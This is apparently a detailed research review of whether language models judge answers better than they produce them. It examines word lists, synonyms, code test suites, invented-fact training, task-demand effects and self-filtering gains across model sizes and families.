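Listing scores varied widely between rules. The 72B model scored 0.73 on words with at least eight letters, 0.52 on words containing "th", 0.36 on double letters and 0.32 on words ending in "s". Chen and colleagues write that listing falls well short of judging on every rule, but they break down only the listing scores by rule. The 14B model's listing score on long words was 0.755, close to its average judging score across all four rules (0.761). The gap on long words could be small, or the model could also be unusually good at judging them.

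The number lists are better evidence that the gap exists. The 7B model classified every number correctly when given them one at a time, but scored only 0.70 when it had to list the ones that satisfied the rule. It could clearly apply the "even" and "prime" rules to these numbers, so the difficulty must lie in writing out the whole set in one pass.

They are also the best evidence that the gap narrows. The gap fell from 0.30 at 7B to 0.21 at 72B, because listing kept improving while judging was already at its maximum. At that rate, listing would need more than two further tenfold increases in size to catch up, although four models are too few for a reliable forecast.

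Changing the prompt or the answer format narrowed the word-list gap but did not close it. Models did almost perfectly, however, when they wrote the rule as a short program instead of listing the words.

### Synonyms and an incomplete dictionary

The synonym gap more than tripled between 3B and 72B, but its size is unreliable because WordNet leaves out many real synonyms. In one item, the task was to list words meaning something from which people make copies. WordNet has "archetype", "original" and "pilot". The 14B model gave only the first two of these, along with "copy", "master", "model", "prototype", "specimen", "standard", "template" and others. "Copy" is plainly wrong, but many English speakers would accept "master" or "prototype", which also counted as errors.

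This problem affects listing more than judging. A model that lists a real synonym missing from WordNet loses precision, but the judging questions rarely include that word, so the judging score isn't lowered in the same way. This inflates the gap, probably more for larger models, since they write longer lists. Dividing average coverage by average precision suggests that the 3B model wrote about 1.5 words for each word in WordNet's set, and the 72B model about 4.5. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is biased and treat the synonym results as descriptive.

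They put more weight on coverage, which rose steadily from 0.233 to 0.581. They argue that a missing synonym can only lower coverage, but if WordNet and the model both omit the same rare synonym, coverage comes out too high. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact values because all four models were tested on the same sets of words, though some of the rise may come from models writing more words per list.

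Judging scores on this test also didn't rise steadily with size, and the 14B model scored below the 7B. Chen and colleagues describe the judging questions as evenly split between true and false candidates. On such a set, always answering yes would give an F1 of 0.67, higher than the 3B and 14B models scored. The F1 scores alone don't show whether these two models could tell synonyms from near misses, because a model that answers no too often can have a low F1 and still do better than chance.

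### Test suites for code

The code gap was largest at 7B, where the model judged solutions well but wrote the worst test suites. The pattern was similar on a second benchmark, MBPP+, which has 378 problems. The gaps there were 0.201, 0.484, 0.366 and 0.267, in order of model size from 3B to 72B.

The suites were far too strict. At 72B, they rejected 97% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 42% of the correct ones. To find out why, Chen and colleagues checked 164 suites that the 14B model wrote from a separate prompt. Only 34 accepted the benchmark's own reference solution. Another 15 crashed, and the remaining 115 ran but rejected the reference solution because one or more of their checks were wrong. For a problem about splitting groups of brackets, for example, the model required an error message for badly formed input, which the problem description never mentions.

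A single bad check makes a suite reject every correct solution. If a suite has ten checks and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. To write a check, the model has to work out what a program should return, and it often gets this wrong, which is a different problem from leaving words out of a list. The code test therefore supports the general claim that models judge better than they write answer keys, but it provides little evidence about listing.

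The judging scores on code also need a comparison with chance. Because 63% of the solutions in the pool were correct, always answering yes would earn an F1 of 0.78, slightly more than the 3B and 14B models scored. Youden's J, which is zero at chance, gives a fairer comparison. For the suites, J is 0.27, 0.17, 0.26 and 0.39 from the smallest model to the largest. The published F1 scores are not enough to calculate J for judging, but they limit its range. It must be at least 0.40 at 7B and 0.59 at 72B, so judging was clearly ahead at those two sizes. At 3B and 14B it could be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.6, so the code test does not show which ability was better at those sizes.

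In software engineering, however, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis found that models were better at writing individual checks for a program than at identifying which existing checks were correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this result and reply that writing one check is much easier than specifying a complete set of acceptable answers. That seems reasonable, but it means judging isn't always the easier task.

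### Other families and a newer generation

The next table gives the word-list results for other models that Chen and colleagues tested without thinking, with Qwen2.5-14B for comparison.

| Model | Listing F1 | Judging F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.439 | 0.567 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.485 | 0.676 | 0.190 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.497 | 0.795 | 0.298 |
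| Qwen3-32B | 0.512 | 0.822 | 0.309 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.259 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.080 |

Llama's gap was larger at 8B than at 3B, while Qwen2.5's narrowed between 3B and 7B. Llama's scores for producing and judging answers both improved, but judging improved more. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly and the models come from different releases, so this is weak evidence that Llama's gap grows with size. It does show that the narrowing among small Qwen2.5 models is not a general rule.

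Differences between families were at least as large as differences between sizes. Mistral 7B had a word-list gap of 0.044, compared with 0.252 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.339 for Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft. A model with a small gap on one test could also have a large gap on another. On code, Mistral 7B had the largest gap of all, at 0.700, because its test suites accepted only 5% of the correct solutions.

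Small details of the set-up can also change these figures. Chen and colleagues found that their software had added an extra marker at the start of every prompt for the Llama and Mistral models. Removing it raised the gap from 0.091 to 0.128 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.148 to 0.190 for the larger one, and lowered Mistral's from 0.079 to 0.044. The error did not affect the Qwen results. A gap of a few hundredths is therefore hard to interpret, even when its confidence interval excludes zero.

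Better training made Qwen3 14B slightly better at both judging and producing answers than Qwen2.5 14B, the same-sized model from the previous generation, but it did not bring the two abilities closer together. On word lists, both abilities improved a little, and the gap went from 0.286 to 0.298, a change well within the margin of error. On code, judging F1 rose from 0.742 to 0.800, and the share of correct solutions that the suites accepted rose from 29% to 32%.

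### The strongest models without thinking

Chen and colleagues tested the two strongest models in the experiment, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, in July 2026 with thinking switched off. They left out Google's Gemini 3 models because thinking cannot be switched off in them. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly closed the gap on word lists, at 0.080, while GPT-5.1's gap was still 0.259. On number lists, GPT-5.1 had the smaller gap, at 0.041 compared with Claude's 0.140.

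Neither model came close to closing the gap on code. On a sample of 80 problems, the gaps were 0.309 for GPT-5.1 and 0.274 for Claude, about the same as for Qwen2.5-72B on the full set. Chen and colleagues conclude that greater capability moves the gap to harder tasks without removing it. The word-list results still count against any claim that the gap is fixed. Claude's word-list score was 0.37 higher than Qwen3-32B's, while its judging score was only 0.14 higher. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses its model's size, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from added parameters. With thinking switched on, the word-list gap almost disappears for both GPT-5.1 and Claude.

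OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, but no test seems to measure both listing and judging in them. The closest evidence on judging comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents that used recent models as reviewers. It shows that even these models can judge some material poorly. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong items and rejected 8% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.15. Claude Fable 5 accepted 93% of the wrong items. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, accepting 40% of the wrong items but also rejecting 58% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.01, about the same as guessing.

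*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts. One question asks which Bruno Mars songs received nominations for a choreography award in years when he was both performer and choreographer. A program pairs each item in the model's list with the closest item in the reference list, and another language model decides whether each pair matches. When the models answered without thinking first, none reached an F1 of 37%. Scores rose sharply when the models could read the Wikipedia page with the answer, so most of the difficulty lay in recalling the facts. The benchmark has no judging questions, so it doesn't show how many of the missing facts the models would have recognised.

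Newer versions do not always give more complete answers, even with thinking. On the questions from Pan and colleagues that have two documented answers, GPT-5.6-Sol gave both 45% of the time, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5.5. Qwen3.6-27B did so 10% of the time, compared with 19% for Qwen3.5-27B.

### An earlier comparison of judging and criticising

The idea that judging might stay ahead as models grow is older than these experiments. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared three abilities: writing an answer (generation), saying whether an answer has a flaw (discrimination), and describing the flaw (critique). The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary of a story set in the video game Minecraft described the setting as a medieval kingdom. Discrimination only requires the model to say that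 something is wrong, whereas a critique has to point out that the summary should mention the video game.

Discrimination is a form of judging, while critiquing requires the model to generate text. The researchers trained each model on all the tasks together, so it used the same weights for every task.

"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" compares generation, discrimination and critique on one scale by measuring how much each could improve the model's answers. The model writes two answers to the same question. The generation score is the average quality of its answers. The discrimination score is the average quality when the model keeps the answer it considers less likely to have a flaw. For the critique score, the model critiques each answer, people rate how serious the criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept. The score is the average quality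 of the answers kept. The differences between these scores are the *generator-discriminator-critique gaps*.

Discrimination beat generation on every task the models could do at all. On summaries, this gap may have grown slightly with scale. Discrimination also beat critique on summaries, by a roughly constant amount from the weakest model to the strongest. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to fault. But Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not express in critiques.

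The artificial tasks gave mixed results. Discrimination beat critique on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the model has to find true/false values that satisfy a formula, but critique did better on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a reading comprehension test. The gap may have shrunk with scale on most of these tasks, but it grew on RACE. The method also favours critiques, because a person, or a program on the artificial tasks, checks whether each one is valid. The model can therefore suggest a flaw it isn't sure about without being penalised if the flaw doesn't exist.

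These results are only indirect evidence about parameter count. The five models had different pretraining data, so Saunders and colleagues measured scale by how well each model predicted the human-written training examples, which tends to improve with size. People rated the quality of the summaries, and they often missed flaws unless a model pointed them out. The discriminator may also have used irrelevant clues, such as a writing style associated with less careful summaries. The study is a precedent for a gap that persists on a realistic task, but it also found that the pattern depends on the task.

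### What theory says about the order

The theorem from Kalai and colleagues gives a more general reason to expect models to judge answers more accurately than they produce them. When its correction terms are small, a model's error rate in producing answers is at least twice its error rate in judging them, so the gap in accuracy is at least as large as the judging error rate. The minimum gap is 5 points at 95% judging accuracy, for example, and zero at 100%, so a perfect judge could also be a perfect producer.

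The inequality contains no parameter count, so it establishes which ability is stronger but not how the gap changes with model size. If larger models judge better, the minimum gap shrinks, but the actual gap can be anywhere above that minimum and could shrink, stay the same or grow. The theorem is consistent with both the number lists, where the gap narrowed, and the word lists, where it stopped narrowing.

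The theorem also cannot explain why the number-list gap exists. Qwen2.5-7B and 72B made no judging errors on that test, so an inequality of this form would allow perfect lists, but their listing scores were only 0.70 and 0.79. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to this experiment, because Chen and colleagues asked the models for a yes or no. It is also most informative for base models, whose probabilities tend to match how often statements are true. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the match was close before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards. A mismatch increases the correction term $\delta$ and weakens the bound, and nearly all the models in the experiment were instruction-tuned.

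The factor of two depends on how many wrong answers are available. For questions with exactly one correct answer among $C$ choices, Kalai and colleagues prove a version with a factor of $2(1 - 1/C)$. This is 1.5 for four choices and 1 for two, so with two choices producing need not be less accurate than judging. The guaranteed lead for judging is largest on open questions with many plausible wrong answers, such as what day someone's birthday is.

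Their theory also sets a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. This minimum depends on how often the facts appear in the training data, not on the number of parameters. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that the gap for facts is robust only within a certain range of exposure.

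## The case that the gap closes once facts are well learned

Davidson and colleagues argue that the gap on facts is a stage of learning, after a model can recognise a fact and before it can produce it. They say larger models get through this stage faster. Their evidence comes from teaching invented facts to open models and testing commercial models on real facts.

### Teaching models invented facts

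No one can easily count how often a model has seen a real fact in training, so Davidson and colleagues made up facts that no model could have seen. One is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used language models to write 150 such facts, 25 in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias). Each fact came with ten differently worded sentences, for a total of 1,500.

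They trained a smaller and a larger instruction-tuned model from each of four families: Llama 3.2 3B and 11B, Phi-4 Mini 3.8B and Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and Qwen3 4B and 14B. The training text contained only statements. After each pass through this text, the models answered questions such as "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" and judged proposed answers, writing out some reasoning first.

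The producing score, $U_G$, is the average probability that the model gives the correct answer. The judging score is

$$U_V = (1-\alpha)A + \alpha R$$

where $A$ is the share of correct answers that the model accepts, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and $\alpha$ is how often a user proposes a wrong one. The experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which makes $U_V$ the same as balanced accuracy.

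### Judging comes first

In every family and at both sizes, models got better at judging the facts before they got better at producing them. For part of training, they judged the facts well above chance but could produce almost none of them. Producing then caught up, and the gap shrank as both scores approached their maximum. This happened faster in the larger models. Phi-4 Mini, the 3.8B model, still had a gap when training ended. The gap did not show in the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training text and could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

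One reason for this order is that an answer must be more probable than every alternative for the model to produce it. Suppose that after some training a model gives "Hoibalbali" a probability of 10% and the name of a familiar drug 15%. Under greedy decoding it will name the familiar drug, although 10% for such an odd word is strong evidence that the model has learned something about the cure.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of size, because the researchers tuned the training settings for each model. Only the two Qwen3 models shared a learning rate and batch size while learning the facts. In addition, Llama 3.2 11B is an 8B text model with added components for images.

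The false statements may also have been too easy to reject. According to the paper's appendix, they paired the invented cure with a real disease, such as malaria. A model could tell these from the true statements by learning only that strange names go together, without learning which cure belongs to which disease. If some models did this, they learned to judge the facts themselves later than the scores suggest.

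### When more exposure does not help

A model may be unable to produce even a well-learned fact if the request has an unfamiliar form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small base model, on 1,000 invented capitals, using only sentences like "The capital of X is Y." They had already trained one copy on other facts in five forms, including questions and dialogues, and the other copy on those same facts only as statements.

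Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the copy with varied practice was right 97.7% of the time and the other copy was never right. Training the other copy four times as long on the capitals left its score at zero. A further copy practised only on the form "Capital of A: B.", with each country paired with another country's capital. It still got 63.9% right on the "- Capital of X:" prompt, so the practice must have taught it how to respond to that form of request.

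Instruction-tuned models have already been trained to answer many kinds of question, which probably explains why the models in the Hoibalbali experiment could answer questions after exposure only to statements. Based on Jang and colleagues' result, exposure seems to close the gap only if the model has already learned to answer that kind of question, though they did not test judging and their largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters.

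### Forgetting and replacing facts

The gap can also reopen after it has closed. After teaching models the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues trained them on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to judge them declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the facts. If production falls close to zero in both small and large models, the larger ones may therefore have a wider gap, because they still judge better.

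Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, found a similar pattern with real facts. They trained three models on medical exam questions, then tested them on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended trivia questions, and on the non-medical part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 44.0% | 64.8% | 65.5% |
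| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.6% | 1.0% | 66.7% | 67.5% |

The two tests contain different questions, but multiple-choice accuracy also barely changed when the researchers turned a set of TriviaQA questions into multiple-choice ones. Much of the drop in TriviaQA scores came from how the models phrased their answers. The grader required an exact match, and in 77.3% of 300 answers newly marked wrong, the problem was length or format. Showing the model four sample answers first recovered 90% of these 300 cases. The 3B model's drop to 1% probably overstates its loss for the same reason. On a measure that gives credit for overlapping words, its score fell from 39.1% to 13.6%.

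In the last experiment with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each fact in all of its training sentences and continued training. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when judging answers they accepted both the new and the old one. The new sentences contained no indication that the old answer was wrong. A high rate of accepting true statements is therefore not enough to show that a model's knowledge is current.

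### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same stages in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models. They could not control these models' training data, so they chose three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024 that differ in media coverage. These were closing values of the S&P 500 share index (the most coverage), scores of NBA basketball games (less) and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers (very little). For each fact, the model had to produce the value, accept the correct value and reject an altered one. The altered index values were within 2% of the real ones and the altered scores within ten points, which made them harder to reject than obviously false answers.

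The results fell into three stages. With very little coverage, models could neither produce nor judge the facts. With more coverage, they could judge the facts but often could not produce them, and with the most coverage they could do both. Recent events tended to be at a later stage than old ones, and share prices reached the last stage earliest. Lottery numbers did not fully reach it in any year.

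Coverage here is an assumption based on the topic and the year, because no one outside the companies can count the relevant documents. The order still matches the experiments with invented facts, where the researchers controlled exposure.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and each asks the model whether their own score is correct. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob's 2.4% of the time, both 9.6% and neither 17.6%. The gap between judging and producing is larger than chance would explain. The model's balanced accuracy in judging is 0.84, which gives a Youden's J (the judging score rescaled so that guessing scores zero) of 0.68,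 compared with 0.50 for producing.

Davidson and colleagues also use the three stages to explain a conflicting result from Song and colleagues, who found no gap for Qwen2 models on Natural Questions, a set of real factual questions. On this account, the models may already have learned those facts well enough to reach the third stage. That is possible, but a model in the first stage would have no real gap either, so the explanation needs separate evidence of how well the models knew the facts.

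These models also had trouble with facts that had been replaced. Davidson and colleagues asked them about the Billboard Hot 100, a music chart that changes every week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference faded as the weeks got further apart.

### Smaller versions and more reasoning

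GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 each come in three sizes. The smaller ones are *distilled*, meaning they learned partly from a larger model's outputs. The table gives average scores across share prices, basketball and lottery numbers. The last column is calculated from the published judging scores.

| Model | Producing | Judging | Raw gap | Judging as Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
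| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the gap, and the raw gap does grow as the models get smaller. But the widening disappears once we correct for guessing. J, the judging score after this correction, is within 0.04 of the producing score for every model except GPT-5.4 nano. We would expect this if a model either knew each fact fully or guessed. Forgetting a fact would then lower the producing score for that fact to 0 but the judging score only to 0.5, so the raw gap would grow even though the model no longer recognised the fact.

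The 2013 basketball scores show that these averages can hide a real gap on moderately covered facts. For GPT-5.4's two averages to be level, its score for producing answers must be higher than J on some other facts. This is probably because the model tends to say yes, as it accepted 36% of the wrong statements overall.

GPT-5.4 nano scored zero on producing answers partly because it often declined to answer, especially about the lottery. It never declined to judge answers, but its judgements were less accurate than chance. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because OpenAI and Google do not disclose parameter counts and Google also compressed Flash Lite's weights to 4 bits.

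More reasoning effort did not close the gap. Raising the setting from "low" to "medium" changed producing scores by at most 0.01 and judging scores by at most 0.04. The higher setting mainly made the GPT models accept more statements. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91% of correct statements, up from 71%, but also 57% of wrong ones, up from 46%.

The comparison covers only these two settings, so it doesn't show what happens with no reasoning or with much more of it. By contrast, thinking almost removed the gap on the word lists for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. A model can use thinking to check 15 visible words one by one, but thinking may not help with a basketball score it can't recall.

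### Harder formats penalise smaller models

There is another reason to expect the measured gap to shrink with size, and it doesn't depend on how well models have learned the facts. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Developmental psychologists call extra requirements like speech *task demands*.

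Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to 13 base models from 1B to 70B parameters in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They predicted that a demanding format would lower smaller models' scores more, so the difference between easy and hard formats would shrink as models grew.

Two of their tests compared producing an answer with choosing one. In the first, the models continued patterns of digits. In the second, they answered trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the choice version, the researchers checked whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

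The other two tests compared asking a model about language with reading its probabilities directly. For grammar, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or checked which one the model gave a higher probability. For word prediction, they measured the probability of a passage's last word, with and without an instruction to predict it.

The difference between formats shrank significantly with size on three of the four tests, but not on the trick questions, where larger models often preferred the tempting answer. Among the model families, Pythia also differed from the pattern, with a fairly flat difference between choosing and producing. Hu and Frank also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through its training. Its scores rose earlier in the easier format, much as judging came before producing in the later experiments with invented facts.

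Chance may explain part of this trend in the tests that compare producing an answer with choosing one. Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. A weak model can choose correctly by luck but almost never produces a correct answer that way. Pythia 1B produced no correct answers to the trick questions, which made its gap infinite. As models improve from such low scores, the measured gap can shrink even if format has no special effect on small models.

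### Newer tests of the prediction

The clearest recent support comes from a test in which guessing gets the same score in both formats. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) repeated the grammar comparison in 101 languages. For the seven languages with the most text online, the gap fell from 0.473 at 1B to 0.070 at 27B in Gemma 3 base models, and from 0.228 to 0.038 in the versions with further training.

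The 1B base model scored at most 0.527 when asked directly, since accuracy can't exceed 1. That is almost chance, yet the model's probabilities favoured the grammatical sentence nearly every time. It had learned the grammar but couldn't answer questions about it in the required format.

In the languages with the least text, the gap stayed near 0.04 for both the smallest and largest models, because they scored close to chance even in the easier format and so had little knowledge for the harder format to miss. The trend also doesn't hold consistently in other model families. The largest Gemma 4 model with further training scored 0.062 higher with direct questions than with probabilities. Both formats involve choosing between two given sentences, so the experiment supports the argument about task demands but doesn't measure the gap between judging and producing.

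*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared choosing answers with producing them by giving 12 models from six providers 2,576 medical exam questions, with and without the four answer choices. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the choices and 50.9% without them. Each provider's larger model led its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the choices and 13.4 points without them, and the lead was wider without them in all six pairs. Removing the choices therefore lowered accuracy by about 33 points for the smaller models and about 30 for the larger ones.

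Guessing can account for this result, although it looks like the predicted pattern. With four choices, a model that knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest scores $k + (1-k)/4$. Offering choices therefore shrinks any difference in knowledge to three-quarters of its size, so a lead of 13.4 points without choices becomes about 10.1 points with them, which is the lead Nananukul and Kejriwal found. After correcting for guessing, the gap is about 25 points for both groups. The experiment shows a large gap at both sizes but no clear evidence that the gap shrinks.

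Removing weights from a model can create a gap that appears only at larger sizes. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights from Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 14B. This made the 8B and 14B models worse at producing answers but hardly affected their multiple-choice accuracy. The smaller models lost at least as much of their ability to choose answers as of their ability to produce them. This may be because larger models store the same information in more places, so enough survives for recognition.

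When the damaged 8B model could choose the right answer but no longer produce it, the answer's first token usually still ranked near the top, with a median rank of 3.5 among more than 150,000 possible tokens. But the questions came with a passage containing the answer, so they tested reading more than memory. Phi-3-mini also had a strong gap despite its small size, and Wen and colleagues do not treat the pattern as a general law.

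### Rare facts and whole lists

Davidson and colleagues show how the gap can close for one fact, but most facts are rare, and a model may never see them often enough to learn them well. They accept that small models cannot store everything and say these models should decline to answer rather than make something up. Larger models can learn rarer facts, as the experiments on topic frequency showed, but this also leaves them with new facts they have only half learned.

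Suppose a small model needs 10 mentions of a fact to recognise it and 100 to produce it, while a larger model needs only 5 and 50. If the number of mentions per fact follows Zipf's law with the exponent of 1.23 that Smith and colleagues estimated for scholarly concepts, the number of facts with at least $n$ mentions is proportional to $n^{-1/1.23}$. Halving both thresholds then multiplies both the number of facts the model recognises and the number it can produce by about 1.76, so the number it recognises but cannot produce also grows by about 76%.

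The thresholds are made up, but the result holds whenever greater model size lowers both by the same proportion. The larger model needs less exposure to learn each fact, yet there are more facts that it recognises but can't yet produce. The gap would then narrow with size on a test of common facts, but could widen on a test of very rare ones.

Lists pose a different problem from the questions in these experiments, which each had a single correct answer. More exposure to facts cannot close the gap that Chen and colleagues found on word lists, because that task gives the model no facts to recall. Even when a list depends on memory, a model that can produce each item in answer to a separate question may still leave some out or stop too early.

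Davidson and colleagues come closest to testing questions whose answer is a list in their experiment with replaced answers. The models had learned two answers to the same question and accepted both, but produced only the newer one. That was the desired behaviour for an updated fact, but if both answers had been correct, the models would have omitted half the list.

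## The case that larger models gain more from judging their own answers

So far, the gap has meant the difference between two test scores. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead define it as the accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers using its own judgement. A large gap in this sense is desirable because the model can improve without outside help. They found that this gain, measured relative to the errors left to fix, tends to grow with pretraining compute, and so broadly with model size.

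### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then judges each answer and discards those it considers wrong. If 22 of the 50 answers it keeps are right, accuracy has risen from 40% to 44%. With $A_{\text{all}}$ for accuracy before filtering and $A_{\text{kept}}$ for accuracy afterwards, the two versions of the gap are

$$\text{absolute gap} = A_{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{all}}, \qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{A_{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{all}}}{1 - A_{\text{all}}}$$

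A model that improves from 40% to 44% accuracy has an absolute gap of 4 points. It could have gained at most 60 points, so its relative gap is 6.7%. A stronger model that improves from 90% to 93% gains only 3 points, but that is 30% of the possible gain. Song and colleagues prefer the relative gap because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its few remaining mistakes are probably subtle. They define the relative gap for each question and then average across questions.

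A model can judge answers far better than it produces them and still gain nothing from judging its own. If all 100 of its answers are the same wrong one, even a perfect judge has no better answer to choose. Filtering a list can remove wrong items but can't add missing ones, and it failed when Chen and colleagues tried it.

### Twenty-one models on school mathematics

The main tests were GSM8K, a set of 1,320 school-level word problems, and MATH, with 5,000 harder problems. For each problem, a model sampled 128 answers and judged each once. Song and colleagues used base models, partly because some developers already train their instruction-tuned models on answers that the models filtered themselves.

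The models judged answers in three ways. In the first, multiple choice, the score was the probability that the model's next word would be "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the second, the model wrote a short justification and then gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the third, a knockout tournament, the model compared answers in pairs and the winners advanced.

The table shows GSM8K results for three of the six families. The score columns use a filter that keeps answers scoring at least 8 out of 10, and the multiple-choice column uses one that keeps the top fifth of answers to each question.

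| Model | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Absolute gap, scores (points) | Relative gap, scores (%) | Absolute gap, multiple choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 | −2.0 |
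| Qwen1.5 72B | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.4 | 3.4 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

When models judged their answers by scoring them, the relative gap rose with size in every family, except for a dip at Qwen1.5 7B. The absolute gap showed no such trend and was about as large at 4B as at 72B in Qwen1.5. Results were less regular with the other judging methods. Filtering by multiple choice lowered the accuracy of the 14B and 32B Qwen1.5 models, and in the tournament the 32B model lost a point while the 72B model gained more than six.

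Song and colleagues also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, and name Qwen1.5 0.5B, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B. Their figures fully support this only for Qwen1.5 0.5B. Under multiple choice, Qwen2 0.5B gained 3.4 points and Llama 2 7B gained 2.2, although none of the three gained as much as one point when it had to write a justification first.

The published relative gaps also seem to have been calculated in two ways. The multiple-choice gaps equal the average gain divided by the average error rate, but the score gaps do not and are probably averages over questions. The score gaps trend upward under either calculation.

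### How accuracy alone raises the relative gap

A rising relative gap does not require better judging. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and as a judge accepts a share $a$ of its correct answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The share of kept answers that are right is $pa/(pa + (1-p)b)$, and putting this into the definition gives

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{p(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

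This grows with $p$ for a fixed judge that does better than chance, such as one that accepts 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0% | 5.0 points | 6.3% |
| 50% | 57.1% | 7.1 points | 14.3% |
| 80% | 84.2% | 4.2 points | 21.1% |

The relative gap more than triples while the absolute gap rises and falls, much as in the measurements. This happens because a more accurate model has more correct answers for the filter to keep.

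A rough check suggests that this explains some of the trend but not all of it. A judge just good enough to give Qwen1.5 1.8B its relative gap of 3.1% would produce a gap of about 7% at the 72B model's accuracy, but the measured gap was 15%. For Qwen2, the same calculation starting from the 1.5B model predicts 15.6% at 72B, slightly more than the measured 14.3%. The larger Qwen2 model was therefore no better than the smaller one at separating its own right and wrong answers. Matching the smaller model may still take more skill, if a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

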